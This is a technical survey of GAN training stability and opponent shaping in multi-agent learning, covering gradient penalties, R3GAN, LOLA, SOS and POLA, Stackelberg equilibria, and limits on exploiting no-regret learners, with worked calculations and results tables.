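Later GANs relied on a different source of stability, a penalty on how steeply the discriminator's score changes as its input changes. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN*, use two such penalties. With a(x) for the discriminator's raw score and γ for the weight, they are

R₁ = (γ/2) E_x‖∇a(x)‖² on real examples

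R₂ = (γ/2) E_z‖∇a(G(z))‖² on generated samples

where ∇ is the derivative with respect to the input image. The discriminator pays both penalties. They differ from the penalty of Nagarajan and Kolter, which the generator pays and which concerns derivatives with respect to the discriminator's parameters.

The Dirac-GAN shows why a flatter discriminator helps. Its discriminator has slope θ_D, so either penalty adds −γθ_D to the rate of change of θ_D. This pulls the slope toward zero and provides the damping that was missing. Unrolling damps the generator's motion instead, and near the fixed point either kind of damping is enough to turn the circle into an inward spiral (own calculation). The slope penalties do not require predicting either network's updates.

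Damping alone does not guarantee variety, so Huang and colleagues also replace the loss with a relativistic one, which compares each generated sample with a real example:

L = E[log σ(a(x) − a(G(z)))]

Here σ is the sigmoid function, the average is over random pairs of real and generated items, and real items should get higher raw scores than generated ones. The discriminator maximises L and the generator minimises it.

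Under the ordinary loss, a single boundary may separate all real data from all generated samples. The generator can then do well by moving every sample just across this boundary, even if they all end up in the same place. Huang and colleagues argue that comparing real and generated samples in pairs keeps a boundary near each real example, which discourages the generator from dropping modes. They cite earlier work showing that the ordinary loss has very many poor local minima, while the relativistic loss has none that correspond to dropped modes.

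Even when a loss has no bad minima, gradient training may not find the good one. Huang and colleagues prove that training with the relativistic loss alone fails to converge on some data, including data concentrated at a single point, as in the Dirac-GAN. They also prove that adding either R₁ or R₂ makes training converge when it starts near the equilibrium, under assumptions similar to those of Mescheder and colleagues.

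Their experiment on stacked digits separates the two ingredients. All four versions use the same kind of small network.

| Loss | Penalties | Modes found | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | R₁ | training diverged | – |
| Relativistic | R₁ | training diverged | – |
| Ordinary | R₁ and R₂ | 693 | 0.927 |
| Relativistic | R₁ and R₂ | 1,000 | 0.078 |

With R₁ alone, both versions diverged early, and no weight between 0.1 and 100 prevented this for the relativistic loss. The local theorem applies only near the solution, and an untrained pair starts far away. Huang and colleagues think that a powerful discriminator can satisfy the penalty on real images while its slope on generated images grows without limit. Using both penalties made training stable, but the ordinary loss still missed 307 modes, which the relativistic loss recovered.

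Huang and colleagues then built a full model, R3GAN, with these penalties, the relativistic loss and a modern network design. It covered all 1,000 modes with a KL divergence of 0.029, which is equivalent to covering about 971 modes equally (own calculation). StyleGAN2, a widely used GAN for images, covered 940 modes with a divergence of 0.42.

The main measure of image quality was the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of features that a trained classifier extracts from real and generated images. A lower score is better. R3GAN scored 2.75 on a dataset of faces, against 3.78 for StyleGAN2. On small ImageNet photographs it scored 2.09, slightly better than the 2.23 for EDM, a diffusion model that needs 79 passes through its network per image, while R3GAN needs one. R3GAN's recall, a measure of variety, was similar to or slightly lower than that of diffusion models.

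Much of the gain in image quality came from the network design. A stripped-down StyleGAN2 had an FID of 12.46 on the faces. The new loss and penalties reduced the score to 11.65, and the new architecture reduced it to 7.05. The later score of 2.75 came from longer training with better settings. Huang and colleagues argue that the stable loss made the redesign possible. This is plausible, but the effect of the loss is hard to separate from that of the redesign itself. They had not tested the model on large ImageNet images or text-to-image generation.

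### Does stability without foresight weaken the case for shaping?

Unrolling lost much of its practical appeal for training GANs once simpler methods could damp cycling and keep samples varied. Gradient penalties need no simulated updates, so they do not depend on the discriminator's next few gradient steps being useful.

The shaping term may still have been useful in the original experiments, since removing it doubled the number of simulated steps needed in the test with a lagging discriminator. The newer methods have also not been compared fairly with unrolling. The R3GAN comparisons include no unrolled GAN, and the older results on stacked digits compare GANs that differ in architecture as well as method. A fair test would add unrolling to the same modern networks, with and without the shaping term, and give each version the same amount of computation.

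Even that test would reveal little about shaping in other games. In a zero-sum GAN, shaping mostly strengthens a correction that anticipation already provides, so, unsurprisingly, other sources of damping can replace it. The methods differ more clearly in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Letcher and colleagues found that consensus optimisation and symplectic gradient adjustment, which had matched LOLA on the GAN, mostly led to defection in this game, while LOLA and Stable Opponent Shaping mostly led to cooperation.

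## When the two losses are not exact opposites

In a zero-sum GAN, the shaping term mostly strengthens the correction that anticipation already makes, and it vanishes when the discriminator is at rest. But most GANs in use train the generator with the non-saturating loss, so the generator can still lower its loss by moving a discriminator that is at rest. The shaping term then pushes the generator to do so, which is a separate effect from strengthening the correction.

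### A GAN that rewards worse samples

A GAN with three parameters is enough to show this (all calculations about it are own calculations). Every real example is the number 1. The generator outputs 1 + θ whatever the noise, so it reproduces the data at θ = 0. The discriminator gives an input x the raw score ψx + b. Suppose ψ and b are both 0, so that it rates every input at ½. Its next step is then

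Δψ = −ηθ/2 and Δb = 0

The slope ψ changes because the real example and the generated sample lie at different points. The constant b stays the same because the real example pushes it up exactly as much as the generated sample pushes it down. After the step, the generated sample's raw score is −ηθ(1 + θ)/2. With one simulated step, the generator's non-saturating loss is therefore

log(1 + exp(ηθ(1 + θ)/2))

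This loss is log 2, or 0.693, at θ = 0, and it falls as θ drops below 0. A generator that already matches the data can thus lower its loss by moving away from the data. The loss is lowest at θ = −½, where the generator outputs ½ instead of 1. The table compares the two positions after one discriminator step with η = 1.

| | Generator on the data (θ = 0) | Generator at ½ (θ = −½) |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminator's slope ψ | 0 | 0.25 |
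| Probability assigned to the real example | 0.500 | 0.562 |
| Probability assigned to the generated sample | 0.500 | 0.531 |
| Non-saturating loss | 0.693 | 0.633 |
| Zero-sum loss, f | −1.386 | −1.334 |
| f without its real-data term | −0.693 | −0.758 |

When the generated sample lies to the left of the real one, the discriminator learns to give higher scores further to the right. But its score is zero at x = 0, so every positive input now gets a positive score, including the generated sample. The discriminator correctly ranks the real sample above the generated one but rates the generated one as more likely real than fake. This error lowers the generator's loss, which depends only on the score of its own sample.

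With the zero-sum loss, the same move hurts the generator, because that loss also includes the discriminator's improvement on the real example, which outweighs the generator's gain from the overrated sample. If we drop the real-data term from f, as in the last row, the move helps the generator again. The incentive therefore comes from the missing real-data term, and would arise with either form of the generator's logarithm. Leaving this term out of the generator's loss doesn't affect standard training, but it does affect unrolled training, where the term depends on θ_G through the simulated discriminator.

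At θ = 0 the predicted discriminator is still flat, so the anticipation term is zero and the whole gradient, η/4, comes from shaping. Simulating more steps reduces how far the generator can move from the data and still lower its loss. With η = 1, a generator at θ = ½ still has a lower loss than one on the data after five simulated steps. By the sixth, the discriminator has lowered b enough to rate the sample below ½, and the advantage is gone, though smaller moves away from the data still lower the loss.

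This incentive need not distort the final samples, because the discriminator keeps learning during training. The running system has a rest point with θ = 0 and a tilted discriminator:

ψ = η/(2 − η) and b = −ψ

The generator is on the data, and the discriminator outputs ½ for it. The discriminator's upward slope pulls the generator to the right as strongly as the shaping term pulls it to the left. With η = 1 and simultaneous steps, a generator that starts on the data beside a flat discriminator drifts from 1 to about 0.58 within three steps, then returns as the discriminator's slope builds up. In this example, shaping changes the generator's path and the final discriminator, but not the final samples.

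### Which losses the unrolling experiments used

Metz and colleagues used the zero-sum loss, including its real-data term, for the eight clusters on a ring. They used the non-saturating loss for the recurrent digit generator and the photographs, although the signs are wrongly reversed in their appendix. They do not say which loss they used for the stacked or the coloured digits.

The ring experiment was also the only one that removed the shaping term, so the results do not show what this term does under the non-saturating loss. It may have helped on the photographs, or the improvement there may have come entirely from anticipation.

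In the small GAN above, a one-step simulation can reward a move that a longer one penalises. This suggests why a single simulated step might have worsened the results on the coloured digits. But one step helped on the photographs, where the loss was non-saturating. The explanation remains a guess until we know which loss was used for the coloured digits.

### How LOLA learners come to cooperate

Outside GANs, learners usually have losses that are neither identical nor exact opposites. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Foerster and colleagues used these rewards, with the row player's first:

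| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Defect | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

In a single round, defecting is better whatever the other player does, yet both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. When the game is repeated, each player can respond to the other's earlier moves. In these experiments, a policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. One such policy is tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

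Against a player that always cooperates, a naive learner gains 1 per round by defecting, so its gradient points towards defection. Against tit-for-tat, a single defection earns 0 now but −3 in the next round, when the other player retaliates. With the experiments' discount factor of 0.96 per round, the total over the two rounds is −2.88, compared with −1.96 for cooperating in both (own calculation). Retaliation thus turns the naive learner's gradient towards cooperation. LOLA's shaping term accounts for this effect.

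The second game was matching pennies, in which one player wins 1 from the other if their coins match and loses 1 if they differ. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to choose heads half the time. Foerster and colleagues trained 50 pairs of each kind. Some used exact gradients, and others estimated them from sampled play.

| Both learners | Tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma | Average reward per round in that game | Nash play in matching pennies |
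|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, exact | 20.8% | −1.98 | 0% |
| LOLA, exact | 81.0% | −1.06 | 98.8% |
| Naive, sampled | 20.0% | −1.98 | 13.2% |
| LOLA, sampled | 66.4% | −1.17 | 93.2% |

The rewards, which are easier to interpret than the 20% figure for naive learners, show that naive pairs almost always ended in mutual defection and LOLA pairs came close to full cooperation. The 20% cannot mean that a fifth of the naive pairs cooperated, since that would have raised their average reward to about −1.8 (own calculation).

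Of the two games, only the prisoner's dilemma distinguishes the effect of shaping from that of anticipation. Matching pennies is zero-sum, so the original LOLA rule and LookAhead again make the same first-order correction. LOLA's success in that game resembles the damping of a cycling GAN. Foerster and colleagues suggest that a LOLA player avoids exploiting a deviation from the equilibrium because doing so would expose it to the opponent's next update. In the prisoner's dilemma, LookAhead mostly leads to defection, so LOLA's cooperation must come from its shaping term.

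Foerster and colleagues note the same similarity to unrolled GANs, where differentiating through the opponent's learning also stabilises a zero-sum game. But they point out that unrolling needs a loss that is differentiable from end to end, which reinforcement learning generally does not provide. They therefore derived a way to estimate the shaping term from sampled actions and rewards.

### Does the other learner lose?

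Unlike a zero-sum game, the prisoner's dilemma allows both players to benefit from shaping. When Foerster and colleagues paired a LOLA learner with a naive one, the LOLA learner received −1.28 per round and the naive learner −1.54. Both scores were better than the −1.99 a naive learner received against another naive learner. Two LOLA learners did best, with −1.04 each.

A learner that expected its opponent to use LOLA, and differentiated through that rule, received −1.17 against a LOLA learner, less than ordinary LOLA would have earned. Foerster and colleagues take this as a sign that LOLA is hard to exploit, but they tested only gradient-based rules and expect that other methods may be able to exploit it.

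Shaping a co-learner can benefit or harm it, depending on the game. In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024) trained an opponent-shaping agent called Shaper against naive learners. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma where cooperating takes a sequence of actions, the co-player earned 21.5 per episode against Shaper, compared with 5.6 and 7.0 against two naive-learning baselines. In the Coin Game, a player gets a point for any coin it collects, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses two points. Shaper earned 4.6 per episode in this game and its co-player lost 3.4, whereas the co-player's result was close to zero against the same baselines.

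### Two shapers on a tandem

Two shapers can also harm each other. Letcher and colleagues imagine two cyclists on a tandem, facing in opposite directions. They apply forces x and y to their pedals, and a negative force means pedalling backwards. Their losses are

L¹ = (x + y)² − 2x and L² = (x + y)² − 2y

Both learners lose when their pedalling forces, x and y, do not cancel out, but each finds it easier to pedal forwards. Two naive learners stop wherever x + y = 1, where their losses sum to zero.

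Suppose one player shapes and the other learns naively. At x + y = 1, the naive player has no reason to move. But if the shaper pushes harder, the naive player reduces its own force on the next step to restore the balance. Because this response lowers the shaper's loss, the shaper keeps pushing and the naive player keeps giving way. With infinitely small steps and a predicted step of α = 0.1, x + y settles at 1.125 while x grows without limit. The shaper's loss then falls forever and the naive player's rises at the same rate (own calculation). The shaper is exploiting the naive player's update rule, even though each of the naive player's steps is a sensible response to the current situation.

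If both players use LOLA, each pushes harder in the expectation that the other will yield, and neither does. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant". The pair can come to rest only where

x + y = (1 − 2α)/(1 − 4α)

For α below ¼, the sum is greater than 1, so the forces are further out of balance than with naive learning. At α = 0.1 the sum is 4/3 and the average loss is 4/9, which matches the result of 300 simulated runs. Smaller values of α reduce the damage but also slow learning.

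In the tandem game, as in the small GAN, the shaping term does not vanish when the other learner is at rest. Only the generator shapes in the GAN, and the discriminator's slope can adjust until the forces on the generator cancel. In the tandem game both players shape, and they reach a balance that is worse for them than the original one.

Stable Opponent Shaping, or SOS, multiplies the shaping term by a weight p between 0 and 1. At p = 0 the players use LookAhead, and at p = 1 they use LOLA. Letcher and colleagues set p at every step according to two rules:

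1. If the shaping term works against the LookAhead update, p is small enough for the combined update to retain a fixed share of LookAhead's progress in its own direction.
2. If the players' naive gradients are small, p can be no larger than their squared length, so shaping fades out near a fixed point.

In the tandem experiments, the fixed share was one half. If SOS starts at LOLA's resting point with α = 0.1, LookAhead and the shaping term are equal and opposite. The first rule therefore sets p to ½, and the players move back at half LookAhead's speed (own calculation). In all 300 runs, SOS reached the original fixed points, with an average loss of 0. In the prisoner's dilemma, it still learned tit-for-tat about as well as LOLA, because the naive gradients were large enough during learning for shaping to take effect.

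Letcher and colleagues prove that with small enough steps, SOS converges to nearby stable fixed points and stops only at fixed points of the original game. In the small GAN, it would stay where the generator is on the data and the discriminator is flat, since all naive gradients are zero there (own calculation). SOS computes one weight from all players' gradients and applies it to all of them, so it suits someone who trains the whole system and wants it to settle. A single learner facing a naive learner that cycles would give up an advantage by using SOS.

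### The same behaviour in different coordinates

A predicted update depends on both the other learner's behaviour and how its parameters represent that behaviour. Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, showed that this representation can determine whether LOLA cooperates.

Zhao and colleagues again used policies with five probabilities of cooperating, but they changed the parameters that control them. In the usual version, each parameter controls the probability for one situation. In theirs, the parameter for cooperating after the other player had exploited one's cooperation also lowered cooperation in the other four situations. The players could still express every policy they could before. Once its settings were tuned, LOLA had always found tit-for-tat with the usual parameters, but it never did in 20 runs with the new ones.

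Neural networks caused similar trouble for LOLA. When the benefit of mutual cooperation was small, it failed to find tit-for-tat with neural networks, although it succeeded with policies that had one parameter per situation. A single LOLA update also produced very different policies from two networks that had the same architecture and behaviour but different weights.

The small GAN has the same weakness. Its discriminator uses the raw score ψx + b. If we write the score as ψ(x − 1) + b instead, the discriminator can represent the same functions and starts from the same flat one. But after one step, the generator's non-saturating loss is log(1 + exp(ηθ²/2)), which is lowest at θ = 0. Moving the generator to ½ then raises its loss from 0.693 to 0.758, so the generator no longer has an incentive to produce worse samples (own calculation). That incentive existed only because the discriminator's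 slope pivoted around 0 rather than around the data.

Zhao and colleagues' remedy, POLA, measures the size of an update by how much the policy changes rather than how far the parameters move. Each player looks for the policy that minimises its own loss plus a penalty for departing from its current behaviour, and assumes the other player does the same. If each of these problems has a single solution, two players that behave identically will update identically, even if their parameters differ.

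Solving the problem exactly usually takes too much computation, so the experiments used approximations based on repeated gradient steps. These found tit-for-tat both when the policy was a neural network and when it had one parameter per situation, and they kept most of their success with the altered parameters. In a harder version, recurrent networks based their choices on the whole history of play. POLA learners almost always cooperated with each other and usually defected against a player that always defected, while LOLA learners often ended in mutual defection. The approximations need many simulated games per update and have more settings to tune.

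POLA also helps when a learner can observe only the other player's actions. In that case, LOLA must estimate parameters that would produce those actions, and different estimates lead to different predicted updates. In the Coin Game, Foerster and colleagues found that LOLA learners picked up coins of their own colour about 80% of the time when they had access to the opponent's parameters, but only about 60% of the time when they used an estimated model. An unrolled generator avoids this problem because it has access to the discriminator's actual parameters. Predicting an update from behaviour alone also requires an assumption about how the other player learns, and POLA's assumption is wrong if that player takes ordinary gradient steps.

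### Opponent shaping in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly moved away from differentiating through a predicted update. The method in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) makes an agent more likely to take actions that benefit its co-player after rounds that went well for the agent, and less likely after rounds that went badly. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to simulated companies and investors facing climate risk. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) uses it to train language models to cooperate without being easy to exploit. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), which describes itself as the first study of shaping between language-model agents, reports that these agents can influence each other's learning through interaction alone, either to exploit or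 to cooperate.

Two papers from 2026 examine how much a shaper needs to know in advance. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, half the time against each other and half against randomly chosen fixed strategies. The agents learned to adapt to an unknown opponent within a game, which made them vulnerable to extortion, and pressure from both sides then led them to cooperate. Without the varied opponents, or with a label identifying each one, they ended up defecting against each other. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, used meta-learning to find an update rule that needs only the agent's own payoffs and experience, which includes the opponent's visible actions. In their own tournament of five small games,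 the rule had the best average score, ahead of methods with access to their opponents' policies or parameters. Developing the rule still required knowledge of learners, since naive learners made up 40% of its initial training opponents.

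## How much a learner can gain from knowing the other's update rule

Shapers differ in how much they know about the other learner, but in some games even perfect knowledge helps little. In a zero-sum GAN, a discriminator that learns well enough limits what any generator can gain, even one that predicts every update exactly. The possible gain can be much larger when the losses are not exact opposites.

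### Leaders and followers

A leader chooses first, knowing that a follower will see the choice and give its best reply. The leader's best choice and the follower's reply form a Stackelberg equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player leads, and each choice is a best reply to the other.

In a zero-sum game, leading is never better than following. If the generator, which minimizes f, leads, the outcome is min over G of max over D of f. If it follows, the outcome is max over D of min over G of f, which is never higher than the first. A following generator can always make the choice it would have made as leader, and the discriminator's committed choice can do no better against that choice than a best reply would. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) adds that following is strictly better if the game has no Nash equilibrium.

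Commitment can pay when interests partly align. Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, illustrate this with two firms that sell the same good at a price of 100 minus their total output. Each unit costs the first firm 5 and the second firm 2. The paper's formulas give these results (own calculation):

| | Output of firm 1 | Output of firm 2 | Profit of firm 1 | Profit of firm 2 |
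|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 30.7 | 33.7 | 940 | 1,133 |
| Firm 1 leads | 46 | 26 | 1,058 | 676 |

Both firms want a high price, so when the first commits to a large output, the second cuts its own to keep the price from falling too far. More generally, if the follower always has a single best reply, the leader does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium.

Sometimes both sides prefer the same order of play. Zrnic and colleagues study people who change their data to get a better prediction from a model. In one example, the model is a linear regression, and people can shift their features by a distance of up to 2 to raise the predicted outcome. They shift by the full 2 if the model leads, but by only 1 if they lead, because a larger shift would make the model rely less on those features. With true coefficients of length 1, the people gain 0.5 by leading and 0.4 by following.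 The model's error above the unavoidable noise is also lower when the people lead, at 0.25 rather than 0.4 (own calculation from the paper's formulas).

### Why the order matters for neural networks

In a convex-concave game, f never curves downwards in the minimiser's choice or upwards in the maximiser's. Under standard conditions, the score is then the same whichever player chooses first. A GAN would be such a game if the generator could choose any distribution and the discriminator could give each point any score. Both orders would give −log 4, as in the example with data points A and B.

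The function f is generally not convex-concave in the parameters of neural networks, so the order of play can matter. In the two-point example, this happens if the generator can produce only A or only B, never a mix. If the generator leads, f is −0.955, as in the earlier collapse. If the discriminator leads, it again scores both points at ½, and f is −1.386 (own calculation). The generator does better by following, and the game has no Nash equilibrium because the two values differ.

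The order also affects which points count as solutions. Take

f = 2xy − y² − x²/2

where the generator controls x and the discriminator controls y. The point x = y = 0 is not a Nash equilibrium, because the generator could lower f by changing x alone. But the discriminator's best reply to any x is y = x, which makes f equal to x²/2. A generator that expects this reply stays at zero. Naive learners that start nearby and take small simultaneous steps also end up there (own calculation).

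Fiez and colleagues prove that, under the usual strict conditions on second derivatives, every stable Nash equilibrium of a smooth zero-sum game is also a local Stackelberg equilibrium. The reverse need not hold. They trained a small GAN on two-dimensional clusters, using both ordinary training and their own method, and examined the second derivatives where each settled. Both had reached points that were Stackelberg but not Nash equilibria, and the networks performed well there.

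They also suggest that the leader's advantage may help explain why unrolled GANs succeed. This is doubtful for the zero-sum loss, because if a global Nash equilibrium exists, the generator gets the same score whether or not it leads. Leading is more likely to help by discouraging collapse.

### A limit on the generator's gain

A generator that knows the discriminator's update rule could still try to gain an advantage while the discriminator is learning, but the discriminator's regret limits that advantage. This regret, R, is the total score of the best fixed discriminator over T rounds minus the total score of the learning discriminator.

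One fixed discriminator answers ½ to every input, which a network can do by setting the weights and bias of its last layer to zero. It scores −log 4 in every round, whatever the generator does. The best fixed discriminator scores at least as much, so

average of f over T rounds ≥ −log 4 − R/T

No generator can push the average below this bound (own calculation), however well it knows the update rule. If R grows in proportion to √T, the most the generator can gain per round shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

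If the discriminator can take any form, the bound becomes an equation. A fixed discriminator would in effect face all the generated samples from the T rounds pooled together, so its best score depends only on the pooled distribution:

average of f = −log 4 + 2 JSD − R/T

Here JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the data and the pooled samples (own calculation). Dropping a mode for the whole of training increases this divergence, but producing different modes at different times need not, even if the generator is collapsed in every round.

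Mode-hopping can therefore benefit the generator. In the two-point example, suppose the generator can move all its samples from one point to the other. The discriminator keeps a separate raw score for each point, starts with an output of ½ at both, and takes gradient steps of size η. In each round, the generator puts every sample on the point with the higher score, and then the discriminator updates. The generator alternates between A and B, so its samples pooled across rounds split evenly, and the average of f settles near −log 4 − η/16. At η = 0.1, the generator gains about 0.006 per round (own calculation).

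This gain depends on keeping the discriminator moving. For a discriminator that starts at ½ and whose objective is concave in its parameters, the gain per round is at most η/2 times the average of ‖g‖², where g is again the discriminator's gradient. Hopping reaches this limit to first order (own calculation). Unrolling works against this gain because it mainly penalises a large ‖g‖². It evaluates the generator's samples against a discriminator that has adapted to them, whereas a hopping generator has switched to other samples by then.

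### Where the limit fails to protect the discriminator

The bound is useful only if the regret R is small compared with the number of rounds T. Gradient ascent can guarantee this if f is concave in θ_D, the gradients are bounded and the step sizes suit T, but not for neural networks in general. In the GAN that Li and colleagues analysed, a discriminator whose two intervals had closed scored 1 in every round and could not recover. If the generator then stays at the wrong means, a well-placed interval would score more in every round, so regret grows in proportion to T (own calculation).

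The bound also does not cover the non-saturating loss, because R measures the discriminator's score, which no longer determines the generator's. In the earlier three-parameter GAN, the generator moved off the data, and this gave both learners better scores than they would have had with a discriminator fixed at ½.

If the discriminator does as well on average as one that always answers ½, the generator's average non-saturating loss must be at least 0.288, compared with 0.693 when every answer is ½. The loss would be 0.288 if the discriminator rated real items at 1 and generated ones at ¾. The generator could therefore gain up to 0.405 in every round, although it may have no way to achieve this (own calculation).

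### Playing against a known algorithm in zero-sum games

The same distinction between zero-sum and other games appears in published theorems about repeated games in which an optimizer knows how the other player, the learner, chooses its actions. A learner is no-regret if its average regret per round tends to zero as the number of rounds grows.

Let V be the optimizer's payoff per round when it leads in a Stackelberg equilibrium. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that in a constant-sum game, where the two payoffs have a fixed sum, the optimizer's average payoff cannot stay above V in the long run. Their proof treats the optimizer's actions over all rounds as one mixed strategy. Some fixed reply to that strategy holds the optimizer to V or less, and a no-regret learner does almost as well as the best fixed reply.

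The remaining gain can still matter over a finite number of rounds. Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024), in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*, calculate it for multiplicative weights, an algorithm that gives each action a weight of exp(η × its total past payoff). They first consider a continuous-time version, in which the learner adjusts at every instant. If the learner has m actions, the optimizer can gain at most ln(m)/η in total. The optimizer can achieve the largest possible gain with a single fixed strategy, because the gain comes from the time the learner takes to abandon bad actions.

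A learner that updates in separate rounds also lags behind the optimizer. In matching pennies, the optimizer plays tails when the learner is evenly split. The learner then leans towards the reply that would have beaten tails, so the optimizer plays heads, which returns the learner to an even split. By alternating these two moves, the optimizer gains an average of tanh(η)/2 per round, or about 0.05 at η = 0.1. The mode-hopping generator exploits the same kind of lag.

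With payoffs between −1 and 1, this lag adds at most ηT/2 to the total. A smaller η reduces the profit from lag but increases that from slow learning. Choosing η to minimize the sum of the two limits gives a total gain of at most √(2T ln m). With two actions and 10,000 rounds, this is about 118, or 0.012 per round (own calculation).

GAN discriminators learn from noisy batches, often with learning rates that shrink over time. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) studies both features in a family of algorithms that includes multiplicative weights, and shows that a learner with both can still be exploited. Under the paper's conditions, a strategy fixed without regard to the number of rounds earns only a bounded total above the game's value. But alternating play can earn an amount that grows at least in proportion to the sum of the learning rates, and this sum grows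 as √T over T rounds if the rates shrink as 1/√t.

They also prove a counterpart to the GAN equation above. The optimizer's gain equals the learner's regret minus what the optimizer loses because its average strategy differs from its best cautious one. These results cover games with finitely many actions, so they do not apply directly to deep networks trained with Adam.

### Linear gains in other games

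Outside constant-sum games, the optimizer can nearly always secure V per round against a no-regret learner. Deng and colleagues prove this under the mild condition that none of the learner's actions is redundant. In some games it can get more, and the extra gain grows in proportion to T. Their example uses these payoffs, with the optimizer's first and ε a small positive number:

| | Left | Mid | Right |
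|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, ε | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

If the optimizer leads and plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner replies with Mid and the optimizer gets −2. If it plays Bottom less often, the optimizer gets at most 0, whatever the learner replies. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

Suppose the learner is mean-based, meaning that it nearly always plays the action with the best total payoff so far, as multiplicative weights does. The optimizer plays Top for the first half of the game, and the learner settles on Left. Then the optimizer switches to Bottom. Left soon loses its small lead over Right, but Mid is so far behind after the first half that it catches up only at the end. The learner therefore plays Right for most of the second half, and the optimizer gets 2 in each of those rounds, for an average of about 1 over the whole game.

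The learner's average payoff is close to 0, and no fixed action would have given it noticeably more, so its no-regret guarantee holds. That guarantee does not limit the optimizer's gain, but a stronger one, called no swap regret, does. A learner has no swap regret if it could not have gained much by replacing one action with another every time it played the first. The learner in the example fails this condition because it would have gained by playing Mid whenever it played Right. Deng and colleagues prove that the optimizer's long-run average payoff cannot exceed V against a learner with no swap regret, or against any no-regret learner with only two actions.

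Finding the best way to exploit a learner can also be hard. Assos and colleagues consider a learner that always plays the best reply to the other player's past actions. They prove that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can get within any chosen percentage of the optimizer's best total in time polynomial in the size of the game, the number of rounds and the required precision. The proof uses short games in which it is hard to tell a perfect total from one that is a single point lower. It left open whether an optimizer could efficiently get close enough to the best total that the average shortfall per round vanishes, or could efficiently exploit slower no-regret learners. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) and *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) have since studied the complexity of this problem.

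### What makes a learner the leader

Training does not designate a leader that moves first. A learner can act as leader by calculating the other's response, or by changing slowly enough for the other to respond.

Fiez and colleagues use both. Write u for the leader's parameters, w for the follower's, and L_u and L_w for their losses. The leader adds a term for how the follower's best reply changes with u:

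dw/du = −(∂²L_w/∂w²)⁻¹ ∂²L_w/∂w∂u

They point out that LOLA's shaping term has the same form, with a fixed step size in place of the inverse matrix. They also let the leader's learning rate shrink faster than the follower's, so the follower eventually stays close to its best reply.

In one test, a Wasserstein GAN was trained to learn how the coordinates of random vectors vary together, in 3, 9 and 25 dimensions. With the generator as leader, training converged in fewer iterations than ordinary simultaneous training, which cycled. The term added to the generator's update probably explains most of the improvement, since the two learning rates started equal and still differed by less than 10% after 10,000 steps. In this GAN, the term is exactly the gradient of Nagarajan and Kolter's penalty, with λ = 1/(2ρ), where ρ is the weight of a penalty that keeps the discriminator's parameters small (own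 calculation). The test is therefore further evidence for this kind of damping, though the iteration counts don't include the extra computation that each leader update generally needs.

Zrnic and colleagues show how update frequency can determine which learner leads and which follows. If a company retrains its spam filter every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers lead, because the filter has responded by the time they judge their results. A company that retrained much less often than the spammers adapted would lead instead. In the theory, a company that leads does not need to know people's update rule, because it tries small random changes to its model, waits for people to adapt, and measures the resulting loss.

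Moving slowly is not enough if the slower learner ignores how the other responds. In the example with the two firms, suppose the first adjusts its output very slowly but follows its naive gradient. The second firm stays at its best reply, but the pair still ends at the Nash equilibrium because the first never counts the second's cut in output as a benefit of producing more. In a zero-sum GAN, moving slowly can be enough, because the response term vanishes once the discriminator reaches its best reply (own calculation).

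In *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) give the two networks separate learning rates and let the generator's shrink faster. They argue that training then converges to a local Nash equilibrium if the gradients change smoothly, the parameters stay bounded, and each learner would settle if the discriminator always kept up. But for f = 2xy − y² − x²/2, these conditions also allow convergence to x = y = 0, which is a Stackelberg equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium (own calculation).

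Their experiments used fixed pairs of rates and measured image quality by FID, which the paper introduced.

| Model and images | Discriminator's rate | Generator's rate | FID, separate rates | FID, equal rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional GAN, faces | 0.00001 | 0.0005 | 12.5 | 21.4 |
| Convolutional GAN, CIFAR-10 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 36.9 | 37.7 |
| Convolutional GAN, bedrooms | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 57.5 | 70.4 |
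| Wasserstein GAN, CIFAR-10 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | 24.8 | 29.3 |
| Wasserstein GAN, bedrooms | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | 9.5 | 20.5 |

Separate learning rates improved every score, but it is unclear whether a faster discriminator was the reason. In the convolutional GANs, the generator had the higher rate, by a factor of up to 50. In the Wasserstein GANs, the discriminator got five updates for every generator update in the equal-rate version, but only one in the separate-rate version. If speed is measured as learning rate times number of updates, the discriminator was slower relative to the generator with separate rates than with equal rates in all five comparisons (own calculation). Being able to tune two rates instead of one may have helped as much as any difference in speed.

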